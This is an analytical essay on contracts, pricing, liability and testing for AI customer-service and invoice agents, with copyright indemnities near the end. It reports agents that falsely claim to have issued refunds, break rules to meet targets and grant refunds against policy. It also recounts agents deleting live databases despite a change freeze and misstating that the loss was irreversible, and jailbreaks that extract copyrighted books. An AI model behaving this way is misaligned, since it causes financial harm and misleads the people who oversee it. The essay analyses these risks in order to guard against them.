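An undated version of Intercom's product terms excludes AI products from any service level agreement. The August 2025 version omits that exclusion, so the uptime promise very probably applies to them now. Intercom seems to have revised the terms since, because the clause numbers in Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' lawyers, don't match the August 2025 version. The guide still refers customers to the accuracy clause, which suggests that the disclaimer remains in force.

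### Zendesk's second check

Zendesk applies a stricter test. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If it did, Zendesk classes the conversation as a *verified resolution*; if not, as a *contained resolution*. Businesses pay only for verified resolutions. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (Tutova, 2026) reports a price of $1.50 per verified resolution for businesses that commit in advance and $2 for those that don't.

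Before Zendesk announced payment for verified resolutions in May 2026, its rules already required a language model to approve resolutions by its messaging and email agents before billing. They did not require this for some simpler tools, such as automatic replies that suggest help articles. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* nevertheless presented the pricing model as new. In *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), Zendesk told customers that they would "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions. The only billing change it announced there was to stop charging for automatic replies sent when its software sorts incoming requests.

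The larger change was to the success rate on the customer's dashboard. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations: 500 end in verified resolutions, 150 end in contained resolutions, 250 go to a person and 100 are only small talk. Zendesk would previously have reported a 50% resolution rate. It now counts contained resolutions too, so it would report 65% for the same conversations. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise, but a manager who missed the notice could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

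In its May announcement, Zendesk described each resolution it charges for as "independently confirmed" by a dedicated evaluation model. The model may be independent of the support agent, but Zendesk runs it and would earn more if it were lenient. Customers can read the transcripts and complain, which probably keeps it from being very lenient.

A more serious weakness is that the verifier, as Zendesk describes it, evaluates only the text of the conversation. If an agent writes that it has issued a refund but hasn't, as GPT-5 often did in Cao and colleagues' tests, the transcript looks the same as if the refund had been issued. The customer might not complain within 72 hours because they expect the money to take a week. The verifier also judges whether the agent satisfied the customer's request, which a refund can do even if it breaks the shop's policy.

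In November 2026, Zendesk introduced a plan called Unlimited, now in early access, that drops the fee per staff seat and charges from $0.99 per "conversational outcome". Tutova quotes Zendesk's definition, which covers an eligible issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both". If the AI fails and a shop's own employee solves the problem, the shop still owes the fee, so the failure costs Zendesk nothing. Zendesk again evaluates the outcomes itself.

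Velasco (2026) notes in *Pricing por resultado en IA* that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot, another business-software company, all charge by outcome but define outcomes differently. Sierra, a start-up, negotiates outcomes with each client and publishes no standard price. These outcomes can include a resolved conversation, an extra sale or a prevented cancellation, and Sierra usually charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. A fee for preventing cancellations needs particular care, because an agent can also earn it by wearing the customer down.

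### Four conversations on two bills

Four customers of the headphone shop illustrate these rules. The first asks how to return a pair and gets the right answer. The second asks about a missing parcel, gets a useless link and closes the window. The third asks about the return deadline, and the agent says 60 days when the policy allows 30. The customer thanks it and tries to return the headphones on day 45. Air Canada's chatbot similarly misled a passenger about fares. The fourth customer asks for a $200 refund after four months, and the agent grants it.

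The table assumes that no customer asks for a person or writes again in the first three days, and that the shop pays Zendesk's committed rate.

| Conversation | Intercom's fee | Zendesk's fee | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | $0.99 | $1.50 | none |
| Abandoned | $0.99, or nothing if Fin detects frustration and hands over | nothing, if the verifier works | the customer still has no parcel |
| Wrong but believed | $0.99 | $1.50 | $200, for the customer or the shop |
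| Solved by breaking policy | $0.99 | $1.50 | $200, for the shop |

Zendesk's verifier affects how much a provider can earn from abandoned conversations. A provider whose agent sends every customer a useless link could earn a fair amount under Intercom's rules, at least until the shop noticed, but should earn very little under Zendesk's. Zendesk therefore has a stronger financial reason than Intercom to test for unhelpful answers.

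Intercom's rules handle the conversation about the deadline slightly better, because they remove the 99-cent charge when the customer discovers the mistake on day 45 and complains in the same chat. Zendesk's published rules settle the charge after 72 hours and include no later reversal. Neither company owes anyone the $200 under its pricing rules.

Neither provider loses money on the fourth conversation. The customer has the refund and no reason to return, and seems satisfied at the end of the transcript. The shop would discover its loss only by comparing refunds with purchase dates, which a few lines of code could do every night. Neither provider's pricing rules include a way for such a check to change the bill.

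### Evidence of overcounting

Independent evidence on how often providers charge for unresolved cases is thin. In May 2025, an Intercom customer posting as bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, went through four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but by the customer's count nine of those were not. That leaves seven real resolutions, or 17.5%, instead of the 40% on the dashboard. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

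A sample of 16 is too small to estimate the rate of false resolutions. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the shop's tickets, the true share could be from about 30% to 80%. A customer who writes a forum post about the problem is also hardly typical. The nine charges total $8.91, and few customers will pay someone to argue over that, so providers are unlikely to face much pressure from billing disputes. The customer was more upset that the false resolutions made Fin's performance reports useless.

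The thread also shows that Intercom sets the rules. Six days earlier, Intercom had announced at a public event that it would not charge for a resolution if a member of the shop's staff replied after Fin. Intercom's staff then wrote in the thread that the announcement was mistaken. Intercom charges unless the customer asks for more help, even if a shop employee steps in to correct a wrong answer from Fin.

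Zendesk received similar complaints. In May 2024, one customer commented under its announcement *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that the count of automated resolutions included conversations in which the user "just left" without a resolution. Zendesk's verifier should now catch many such cases.

Contract terms may be one reason better evidence is lacking. Intercom forbids customers to publish information about how its services perform and classifies that information as confidential. A shop that audited 10,000 Fin conversations would need Intercom's permission to share what it found. Shops therefore cannot easily warn each other about a recurring fault, which lowers the chance that someone finds and traces the harm (*d* in the earlier inequality).

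### What the providers test

Providers argue that payment by result makes them care about quality. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe, the payments company that supplies Intercom's billing software, that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates" and that Intercom succeeds only if its users do. This argument is largely persuasive, because most bad answers to simple questions lead to another question or a request for a person, and then Intercom earns nothing.

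The fee cannot have been the only motive, though. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99, so at first it lost money every time Fin succeeded. It was presumably counting on growth and falling costs, and the chief executive says Fin later reached margins typical of software. A company counting on growth has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to test that isn't in any contract.

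Intercom describes extensive testing. In Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, machine-learning scientist Pedro Tabacof says that the company tests every change, however minor, against the version already serving customers. The comparison covers accuracy, resolution rate, customer satisfaction and response quality. Sher's guide adds the rate of hallucinations, or made-up answers. These measures go well beyond what the fee requires. However, the account, which Anthropic published to promote its Claude models, doesn't include test results that an outsider could check.

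These tests could also miss a refund that breaks the shop's policy, because such a refund would raise both the resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The risk grows as Fin does more than answer questions. Tabacof expected that letting it process refunds and change accounts would lift the average resolution rate from about 50% to as much as 80% or 90%. Intercom would thus gain the most new revenue from the actions that could lose a shop the most money.

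Intercom leaves part of the testing to the shop. Sher's guide makes customers responsible for validating Fin's training, including its task instructions, before they deploy it. This is partly reasonable because the shop knows its refund policy best and bears the loss. But Intercom chooses the underlying models, can combine several, and continually evaluates alternatives. A shop that tested Fin in January may be using a different model by March and would have to repeat its tests to know whether Fin still follows the policy.

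According to OpenAI, one of its suppliers, Zendesk tests models before deploying them and then tracks the resolution rate, the response time and how often people edit the AI's work. It can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours. That is enough time for many automated tests, but not enough to see whether the new model's first conversations stay closed for 72 hours.

τ-bench, released in 2024 by Sierra researchers Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn, Pedram Razavi and Karthik Narasimhan, comes closer to testing for the refund problem. This is the benchmark in which Cao and colleagues later found policy violations among the successful runs. A language model plays the customer, and the benchmark checks the database at the end, so an agent that gives an unwarranted refund should fail even if the customer is pleased. The agent must also give the customer any required information.

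The benchmark also measures reliability over repeated attempts, using a score called pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%. The researchers average these estimates over all tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

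Sierra's published scores are for models, so they provide little evidence of how thoroughly it tests the agents it builds for clients. The models have improved greatly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 92% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. An agent with that average could have a pass^8 anywhere from 51%, if every task had the same 8% chance of failure on each run, to 92%, if it always failed the same 8% of tasks. A shop should much prefer the second agent, because the shop could learn which requests the agent gets wrong and send them to its staff.

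## Agent contracts modelled on outsourcing

A company that pays an outside firm to process its invoices usually gets more protection than Intercom gives a shop for Fin's wrong answers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) proposes terms for AI agents similar to those used in this kind of arrangement, known as business process outsourcing. The proposal is for agents that a provider builds for one function and that the buyer can hardly adjust. The case for these terms is weaker when the buyer builds and directs its own agents with a general-purpose tool.

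| Clause | Typical software contract | Outsourcing-style contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access to a hosted platform | Tasks the provider will complete, limits on what its agents may do, and points at which they must ask a person |
| Warranty | None, or conformity with the documentation | Professional, diligent work to industry standards, within the law and the agent's authority |
| Service levels | Uptime, often 99.99% | Results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly |
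| Indemnity | Often only third-party intellectual-property claims | Also third-party claims over acts outside the agent's authority |
| Audit | A general report on the provider's controls | Logs of the agent's decisions, open to the buyer |

Mayer Brown offers these terms as a starting point for negotiation. Faegre Drinker found that most agent vendors still use standard software agreements, so probably few buyers have secured all of Mayer Brown's terms.

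### Tests to run before signing

Suppose the scope clause lets an invoice agent pay any bill that matches a purchase order, but requires a person's approval before it changes a supplier's bank details. Before signing, the provider should send the agent new bank details in many forms, such as a polite letter, an angry message from someone claiming to be the finance director, or a new account number at the foot of an ordinary invoice. It should repeat the test while the agent has a backlog and a month-end target, since Li and colleagues found that many models break rules to hit targets. The provider could also remove the agent's ability to edit bank details, and would then only have to test that the agent can't get around the restriction.

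The warranty covers the agent's work "as if performed by people", so the provider needs to know how well people would have done the same work. It could give the same few hundred past invoices to the agent and to experienced clerks, then have someone grade the results without knowing whose they are. The grader should look at the worst errors as well as the average, because an agent can make fewer typing mistakes than the clerks and still pay one invoice twelve times, which no competent clerk would do.

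Testing an agent against a service level requires larger samples. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests statistical acceptance tests on an agreed set of cases, because an agent's output varies and one successful test proves little. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, an agent must process 299 invoices without an error. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. A test of 2,500 invoices can allow 16 errors at the same confidence level, and the same agent would pass it about 87% of the time.

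For the indemnity, the provider has to test whether the agent could harm outsiders. It could check whether the agent reveals one supplier's prices to another, or whether instructions hidden in an invoice can make it send out confidential files. A provider of hiring agents could submit identical applications under different names to see whether the agent treats them differently.

The audit clause calls for a test of the logs themselves. The provider could run 100 payments and ask an auditor to work out from the logs whom the agent paid, on what evidence and with which version of the model. The auditor should then compare these findings with the bank statement, because an agent's own account of its work can be false. Good logs also raise *d* in the earlier inequality, the probability that someone finds an error and traces it to the provider.

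Mayer Brown also advises buyers to forbid providers from using their data to improve a model without their approval. This sensibly protects confidential data, but the invoices an agent got wrong are probably the best material for its next tests. A buyer who wants the provider to learn from the agent's mistakes should approve that use.

### One fraudulent invoice under two contracts

Suppose a manufacturer sends the agent 10,000 invoices a month and pays $2 for each one it processes, or $240,000 a year. A fraudster poses as one of the manufacturer's steel suppliers, announces a new bank account and sends a $400,000 invoice that matches a real purchase order. The agent changes the account without asking anyone and pays. By the time the real supplier asks for its money, the fraudster has emptied the account. The supplier also holds back a delivery, which costs the manufacturer $50,000 in lost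 profits.

Under software terms, the manufacturer probably recovers nothing, because the platform was running and the provider never promised that the agent's decisions would be right. If the documentation had promised a fraud check, the manufacturer might have a claim, but the provider would owe at most $240,000 and nothing for lost profits. The provider could also argue that the stolen money was an indirect loss.

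Outsourcing terms can produce the same result. The agent processed 9,999 of the month's 10,000 invoices correctly, or 99.99%, so under a 99% target the manufacturer gets no service credit. Even if 150 invoices had gone wrong, a credit of 10% of the month's fees would have been $2,000. Mayer Brown notes that a provider may insist on service credits as the buyer's only remedy for poor performance. The manufacturer would then bear the whole loss.

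The manufacturer does better if it can also sue for breach of warranty, because the agent exceeded its authority when it changed the bank details. The indemnity covers only claims by third parties, so it doesn't help. The real supplier is a third party and could sue for its $400,000, but the manufacturer owed that money anyway.

This table assumes that the contract excludes lost profits and, except in the fourth row, caps liability at twelve months of fees.

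| Terms | Manufacturer recovers | Manufacturer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Software contract | $0 | $450,000 |
| Outsourcing contract, service credits as sole remedy | $0 | $450,000 |
| Outsourcing contract, claim for breach of warranty | $240,000 | $210,000 |
| The same, with a cap of three years' fees | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Outsourcing contract, but a clerk approved the payment and the contract excludes approved actions | $0 | $450,000 |

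In the third row, the provider loses 120,000 times the fee it earned on the invoice, which gives it a strong reason to test for changed bank details. A provider can therefore offer every clause in Mayer Brown's proposal and still remove most of its reason to test by adding one sentence about service credits.

### What model developers promise providers

The provider would probably have to pay the $240,000 itself. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer receives the model's output "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and must decide for itself where human review is appropriate. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and caps its liability at the previous twelve months' fees.

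The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has the same cap and makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the output's accuracy. OpenAI is slightly more generous than Anthropic, since it warrants that its services will match their documentation and lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version keeps those exceptions, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Neither company indemnifies customers against lawsuits over a model's output or actions, except for intellectual-property claims.

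OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, place responsibility for agents on the customer even more directly. Customers who use OpenAI's agentic features are responsible for the agents' actions, for overseeing them and for any transactions made on the customers' behalf. If the provider built its invoice agent on those features, it is responsible for the $400,000 payment under its contract with OpenAI.

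Suppose the provider has 50 clients like the manufacturer, earns $12 million a year from them and spends $1.2 million on a model. An update to the model makes the agent accept changed bank details, and fraudsters take $400,000 from each client before anyone notices. With a twelve-month cap in every contract, the provider owes 50 × $240,000, or $12 million, which is its entire revenue for the year. The model developer would owe the provider at most $1.2 million under the cap, and probably owes nothing because it never promised that the agent would make sound payments.

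Losses can also move from the developer to the provider. OpenAI requires its business customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the liability cap doesn't limit that duty. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. A provider that builds on Anthropic's models may therefore have to guarantee accurate invoices while warning the manufacturer about the text the agent works from. The provider can reasonably do both if it checks the model's work before acting on it.

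This squeeze gives a provider that has already accepted outsourcing terms a good reason to test every new model version before using it, but it also gives other providers a reason to refuse those terms. Mayer Brown expects companies that assemble agents from other firms' tools to resist guaranteeing tools they don't control, and to present their choice of tools as a recommendation that the buyer accepted.

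### American law on goods and services

If the contract doesn't set a standard of quality, American law supplies one, which differs for goods and services. For sales of goods, nearly every state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which a merchant automatically promises that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose (the *implied warranty of merchantability*). A seller who knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement also promises that the goods suit that purpose. A buyer with defective goods doesn't need to prove that the seller was careless.

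Someone who sells a service normally promises only reasonable care and skill. In *Milau Associates v. North Avenue Development* (1977), a pipe serving a warehouse's new sprinkler system burst and soaked textiles stored there. The jury found no negligence. New York's highest court treated the installation as mainly a service and refused to imply a warranty that the pipe would hold, so the owners of the textiles recovered nothing.

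When a contract includes both goods and services, most courts ask which one predominates. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods. Hosted software fits that category less well because the buyer receives no copy, and a processed invoice looks even more like a service. A manufacturer that switches from buying invoice software to buying processed invoices may therefore lose an implied warranty and have to prove that the provider was careless.

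But the provider's testing is relevant in a dispute about carelessness. Fraudsters have sent companies false bank details for years, so a provider that never tested for this fraud would have trouble showing reasonable care. Good test records would help a provider's defence.

Mayer Brown's warranty includes a similar standard and applies it to the agent as well as to the people who build and monitor it, so the provider can't easily argue that its staff were careful and only the software made a mistake. Because the standard is in the contract, the buyer can also sue for breach of contract. This helps because many states restrict negligence claims between contracting parties when the loss is purely financial.

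Disclaimers also work differently for goods and services. A seller of goods can remove the implied warranty of merchantability with a conspicuous written disclaimer that mentions merchantability, or by selling the goods "as is". This is why so many software contracts contain a paragraph in capital letters. Services carry fewer implied warranties, so providers mainly try to limit their liability for negligence. Courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, but many read them narrowly and refuse to apply them to gross negligence or deliberate harm. OpenAI and Anthropic prepare for classification as either goods or services by disclaiming merchantability in capitals and capping damages.

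### The provider's objection

Providers have a reasonable case against unlimited liability. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that making a vendor liable for every consequence would turn it into "an insurer of decisions it cannot control". A vendor might build a sound financial model and then face a claim from a customer who entered bad data. The potential damages may also be out of proportion to the vendor's fee.

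With the manufacturer's figures, the provider's best argument against covering fraud losses in full is its fee of $2 an invoice. If the agent pays one $400,000 fraud in every million invoices, full cover costs 40 cents an invoice, a fifth of the fee. If it pays one in every 100,000, full cover costs $4, twice the fee. A provider that hasn't tested its agent against fraud has little idea which rate is closer to the truth, so it would be wise to refuse full cover.

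Morgan Lewis proposes dividing the risk between the vendor and the customer. The vendor would be responsible for producing work that meets the specification, including appropriate testing, and the customer would be responsible for how it uses the work. For example, a vendor would be liable for a security flaw in the code it delivered, but the customer would bear the risk if it changed the code without retesting it.

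This division suits a report or software, which the customer can examine before using. It works less well for the invoice agent, which decides to pay and pays within seconds. The manufacturer decided only to buy the service, while the provider chose the model, wrote the agent's instructions and gave it the power to edit bank details. Under Morgan Lewis' principle that risk should sit with the party in control, the provider should bear most of this loss.

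Morgan Lewis also suggests correcting or redoing the work as the first remedy for ordinary defects. For the fraudulent invoice, that would mean processing it again properly, and the manufacturer would pay a second $400,000, this time to the real supplier.

### When human review moves the loss

Mayer Brown would release the provider from its indemnity for any action that the agent referred to the buyer's staff and they explicitly approved. Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that result from the buyer's failure to do an agreed review. Each exclusion seems fair by itself, but a provider could ask for both and apply them to its warranty as well. The manufacturer would then bear the loss on any referred invoice, whether its clerk approved the payment or failed to review it. The provider would remain liable only if the agent paid without referring the invoice or ignored a rejection.

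Whether the review is a real safeguard depends partly on how many invoices the agent refers. If it refers 5% of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices, one clerk working 160 hours a month has about 19 minutes for each. If it refers half of them, the clerk has less than two minutes for each and will probably approve most without checking them closely.

An outcome fee gives the provider some reason to limit referrals, unless customers also pay for referrals, as Intercom's do for procedure handoffs. A provider paid either way can reduce its liability by referring every doubtful invoice, without losing its fee.

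The reviewer also needs the right information. An approval request that gives the supplier's name, the amount and a matching purchase order would look fine to most clerks. If it omits the supplier's change of bank account, the clerk approves the payment without seeing the fact that mattered, and the provider can still cite the approval.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. But Green was writing about government decisions, and a clerk who checks a bank account against a supplier file has an easier job than an official who second-guesses a risk score.

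The manufacturer could test its own clerks by adding harmless fake invoices to the queue. If they reject 19 of 20, their review adds protection, and the provider can fairly rely on their approval. If they reject only three of the 20, the clause mostly shifts blame. A fair clause would excuse the provider only when the request showed the changed account and the clerk had enough time to check it.

### How companies have handled losses so far

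In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had imposed a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion, but he tried and recovered the data.

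NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". A refund of fees bears little relation to the value of a lost database, so Lemkin was fortunate that the agent was wrong when it said the data could not be recovered. Masad also announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

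In April 2026, an agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption.

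Railway, the company that hosted the database, restored it from disaster backups within 30 minutes after its chief executive and PocketOS' founder made contact. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found an access key on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out at once. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface.

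Neither Leib nor Abdelwahab mentions any payment to PocketOS. Railway did the repair work, though it hadn't sold the agent. The founder's post about the deletion had more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin had also complained in public. Customers with smaller audiences may not get a chief executive's help so quickly.

Both companies responded mainly by restricting what an agent can destroy. Such restrictions can be cheaper and more reliable than testing the agent's behavior, because they limit the damage even when the agent misbehaves. But both companies added them after the damage had occurred. Testing how an agent with a powerful key responds to a failed login might have revealed the weakness at Railway earlier.

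In a larger dispute, Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs about 111 Pizza Hut restaurants, sued Pizza Hut on 6 May 2026 over Dragontail, according to PPC Land. Dragontail is an AI system that manages kitchen orders and deliveries and belongs to Pizza Hut's parent company. Chaac claims the system cost it about $100 million in business and enterprise value.

According to Restaurant Dive's report on the complaint, Chaac relied on DoorDash delivery drivers, while Dragontail was designed mainly for restaurants with their own drivers. Chaac alleges that Dragontail let DoorDash drivers see more of the kitchen's work, so some waited up to 15 minutes to collect several orders at once while finished pizzas sat in the store. Chaac's New York sales went from 10.19% annual growth to a 9.78% decline in the quarter of the rollout. Pizza Hut said it was reviewing the claim. Pizza Hut's sales were also falling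 nationally, so Chaac will have to separate the system's effect from the chain's wider decline.

The case is only a partial guide to agent contracts. Chaac is suing for breach of its franchise agreement and says Pizza Hut required it to use the system (Vigliarolo, 2026, *Frustrated franchisee sues Pizza Hut over crappy kitchen AI*). An ordinary buyer of an AI agent would have more choice of product but could find it harder to recover this kind of loss. Under exclusions like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, a claim for lost profits would probably fail even if the buyer proved that the system didn't work.

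## Copyright indemnities for AI output

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promise to indemnify business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. If a model copies a page of someone's novel, its developer will usually defend the customer in court and pay the damages, whereas it would probably pay nothing if the model mistakenly sent $400,000 to a fraudster. Copyright is therefore a good place to check whether indemnities lead to safeguards.

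Customers had good reason to want an indemnity. Under American law, a company can infringe copyright without knowing that it has copied anything, and a customer that can't inspect the model's training data can't tell which sentences in the output came from someone else. Damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 for each registered work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

In November 2022, programmers sued over Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over its Copilot products and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they had used its filters (InfoQ, 2023). By the end of 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM had also announced intellectual-property protections, according to the law firm Proskauer.

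*Shared fate* (2023), by Google executives Suggs and Venables, explains that Google already indemnified all its customers against intellectual-property claims about its services, including claims about training data. The new promise extended this indemnity to claims about what its models produce.

### What the four companies cover

Microsoft covers its Copilot assistants and Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which it sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI covers companies that build on its models, along with customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. Its output clause doesn't name the ChatGPT Business plan.

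Google's indemnity covers paid use of listed services with its own models, under a clause that appears in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. In April 2026, the models on Google Cloud's (2026) list included Gemini, the image generator Imagen and the video generator Veo. Anthropic's indemnity covers paid use under its commercial terms, including claims about training data.

None of the four applies its usual liability cap to these promises, at least in its standard contracts. The developer therefore bears nearly all of a covered loss, though the exclusions limit how many losses are covered. By contrast, the provider of the invoice agent could recover at most a year's fees from its model developer. OpenAI also agrees not to materially weaken its output indemnity without the customer's written consent.

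| Excluded when | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer knew or should have known about the infringement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The claim concerns a trademark | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The customer disabled a filter | yes | yes | yes | no such clause |
| The customer changed the output | only if it should have expected infringement | yes | yes | if the claim arises from the change |

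Indemnities often exclude new features. OpenAI excludes beta services from all its indemnities. Google Workspace (2026) does the same for preview features and limits Google's liability for them to at most $25,000. A provider that builds on preview features therefore takes on more legal risk with them than with established features, which have had more use.

OpenAI also excludes output that the customer has combined with products from other companies. Agent providers do this constantly, for example when their software inserts a model's text into another company's email system. Read literally, the exclusion could remove much of the protection for agents. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

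The deployer may have no protection, because each developer promises to defend only its own customers. If a Claude model copied a paragraph into one of Fin's answers, Anthropic's promise would protect Intercom. The shop using Fin would need a separate promise from Intercom, whose product terms provide no indemnity for output.

### Microsoft's required safeguards

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the most detailed conditions, which apply to Azure OpenAI and other products whose safety settings the customer can change. A customer using a Copilot with fixed settings has only to leave the product's safeguards alone and meet the general conditions.

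Azure customers must include an instruction in their product telling the model not to infringe copyright. They must also test the product for copied material, fix any significant and continuing copying, and keep a report of the results. Products for open-ended writing also need filters for copied text and *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), both set to blocking mode.

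For code, the customer can block matches or let the filter label them with their source and licence. A customer that chooses labels must follow the cited licence, which might require it to credit the original programmer or publish its own source code. GitHub customers have the same choice. Microsoft requires no additional filter for image generators.

| Safeguard | What Microsoft provides | What the customer must do |
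|---|---|---|
| Copying filters | the detectors | block copied text; block copied code or follow its licence |
| Jailbreak filter | the detector | keep it in blocking mode |
| Instruction to the model | a sample | put one in the product |
| Tests | guidance | run them, fix significant copying and keep the report |

The testing requirement is unusual because it makes millions of dollars of protection depend on whether the customer has tested for copying. But Microsoft sets no minimum number of prompts, doesn't define "significant" copying, and asks for the report only after a claim. As with the invoice agent, 299 clean runs would show only that the copying rate was probably below 1%. At a million articles a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 articles with copied text.

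Customers usually have six months to adopt a new requirement. When a claim arrives, they must prove that they met every relevant condition, so a company may learn only then that it has lost its protection.

### A customer that switches off the filter

Suppose a provider sells travel guides written by an agent on Azure OpenAI. It produces 20,000 guides a year and earns $50 for each one a client accepts. The copied-text filter blocks one draft in 500, so the provider loses 40 fees, or $2,000, a year until an engineer switches the filter off.

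One guide then repeats 900 words from a rival's book. The rival sues the provider and wins $30,000, and the provider's lawyers cost another $200,000. Under its terms, Microsoft owes nothing, whether or not the filter would have caught the passage. If the rival also sues Microsoft, the provider may have to defend Microsoft, because the copyright commitment suspends that duty only for customers that meet its conditions.

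| What the provider did | Who pays the $230,000 |
|---|---|
| Met every condition, but the filter missed the passage | Microsoft |
| Switched the filter off | the provider |
| Kept the filter on but never tested the product | the provider |
| Released the text before the filter had finished, and the filter later flagged it | the provider |
| Kept the filter on but knew the passage was the rival's | the provider |

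The outcome fee gave the provider a reason to remove the filter, since the provider earns nothing for a blocked draft. If Microsoft paid whether or not the filter was on, switching it off would always save the provider $2,000. Under the actual terms, which require the filter, switching it off makes financial sense only if the yearly chance of such a lawsuit is below about 0.9%. The requirement therefore reduces moral hazard, much as an insurer's requirement for a smoke alarm does.

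It also gives Microsoft some reason to improve the filter, since Microsoft pays for copies the filter misses. That reason is weaker if many customers fail to meet other conditions. If half of all customers facing lawsuits had never written a test report, Microsoft would not have to cover their claims, even when its filter had missed the copying.

OpenAI and Google would also refuse to pay a customer that had disabled a relevant filter. Anthropic has no such clause, so a customer that removed its own copying filter might still be covered, though an arbitrator could treat the removal as evidence that the customer should have known about the risk.

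### Did the promises produce the filters?

GitHub was checking Copilot's suggestions for copied code before anyone sued over the product. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021), GitHub researcher Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial. An automatic search found long overlaps with the training code in 473 of them, or about 0.1%. After removing repeats and standard sequences that any programmer might write, Ziegler counted 41 real cases of copying, or about one for every ten weeks that one person used Copilot.

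Most of the 41 passages Copilot copied appeared in its training data more than a hundred times. Copilot tended to copy when a file was nearly empty and gave it little context, and in one case it began a file with a well-known software licence. Ziegler recommended telling users when a suggestion matched existing code and where that code came from.

GitHub released its filter in June 2022, about five months before the lawsuit and more than a year before Microsoft announced its commitment, so the commitment can't have prompted the first filter. Fear of a lawsuit might have prompted it, and having the filter may have made the commitment affordable.

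The promise changed what Microsoft asked of customers. Since November 2023, GitHub customers have had to block matches or follow the cited licences to keep their protection. Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI that month, and the testing and filter requirements began on 1 December. Microsoft seems to have introduced its copied-text filter for Azure at about the same time, so the promise may well have hastened that filter's release. But no published study compares copying rates before and after these changes or shows how many customers comply.

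The filters can also miss near-copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data. Models could still produce near-copies, sometimes after only a small change to the style of the prompt. Similar prompt changes also produced near-copies from Copilot with its filter on. A lightly altered copy can still infringe copyright, so a customer can meet Microsoft's filter requirement and still publish infringing output.

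In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models more than a year after the indemnities appeared. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of it, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0% before refusing to continue.

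The settings varied between models, so the exact ranking means little. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all offered customers similar indemnities, and these evidently hadn't led to equally strong safeguards. The indemnities also gave the companies little reason to prevent this kind of copying, because they don't cover a customer that deliberately extracts a novel and so knows it is infringing.

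### Lawsuits against the developers

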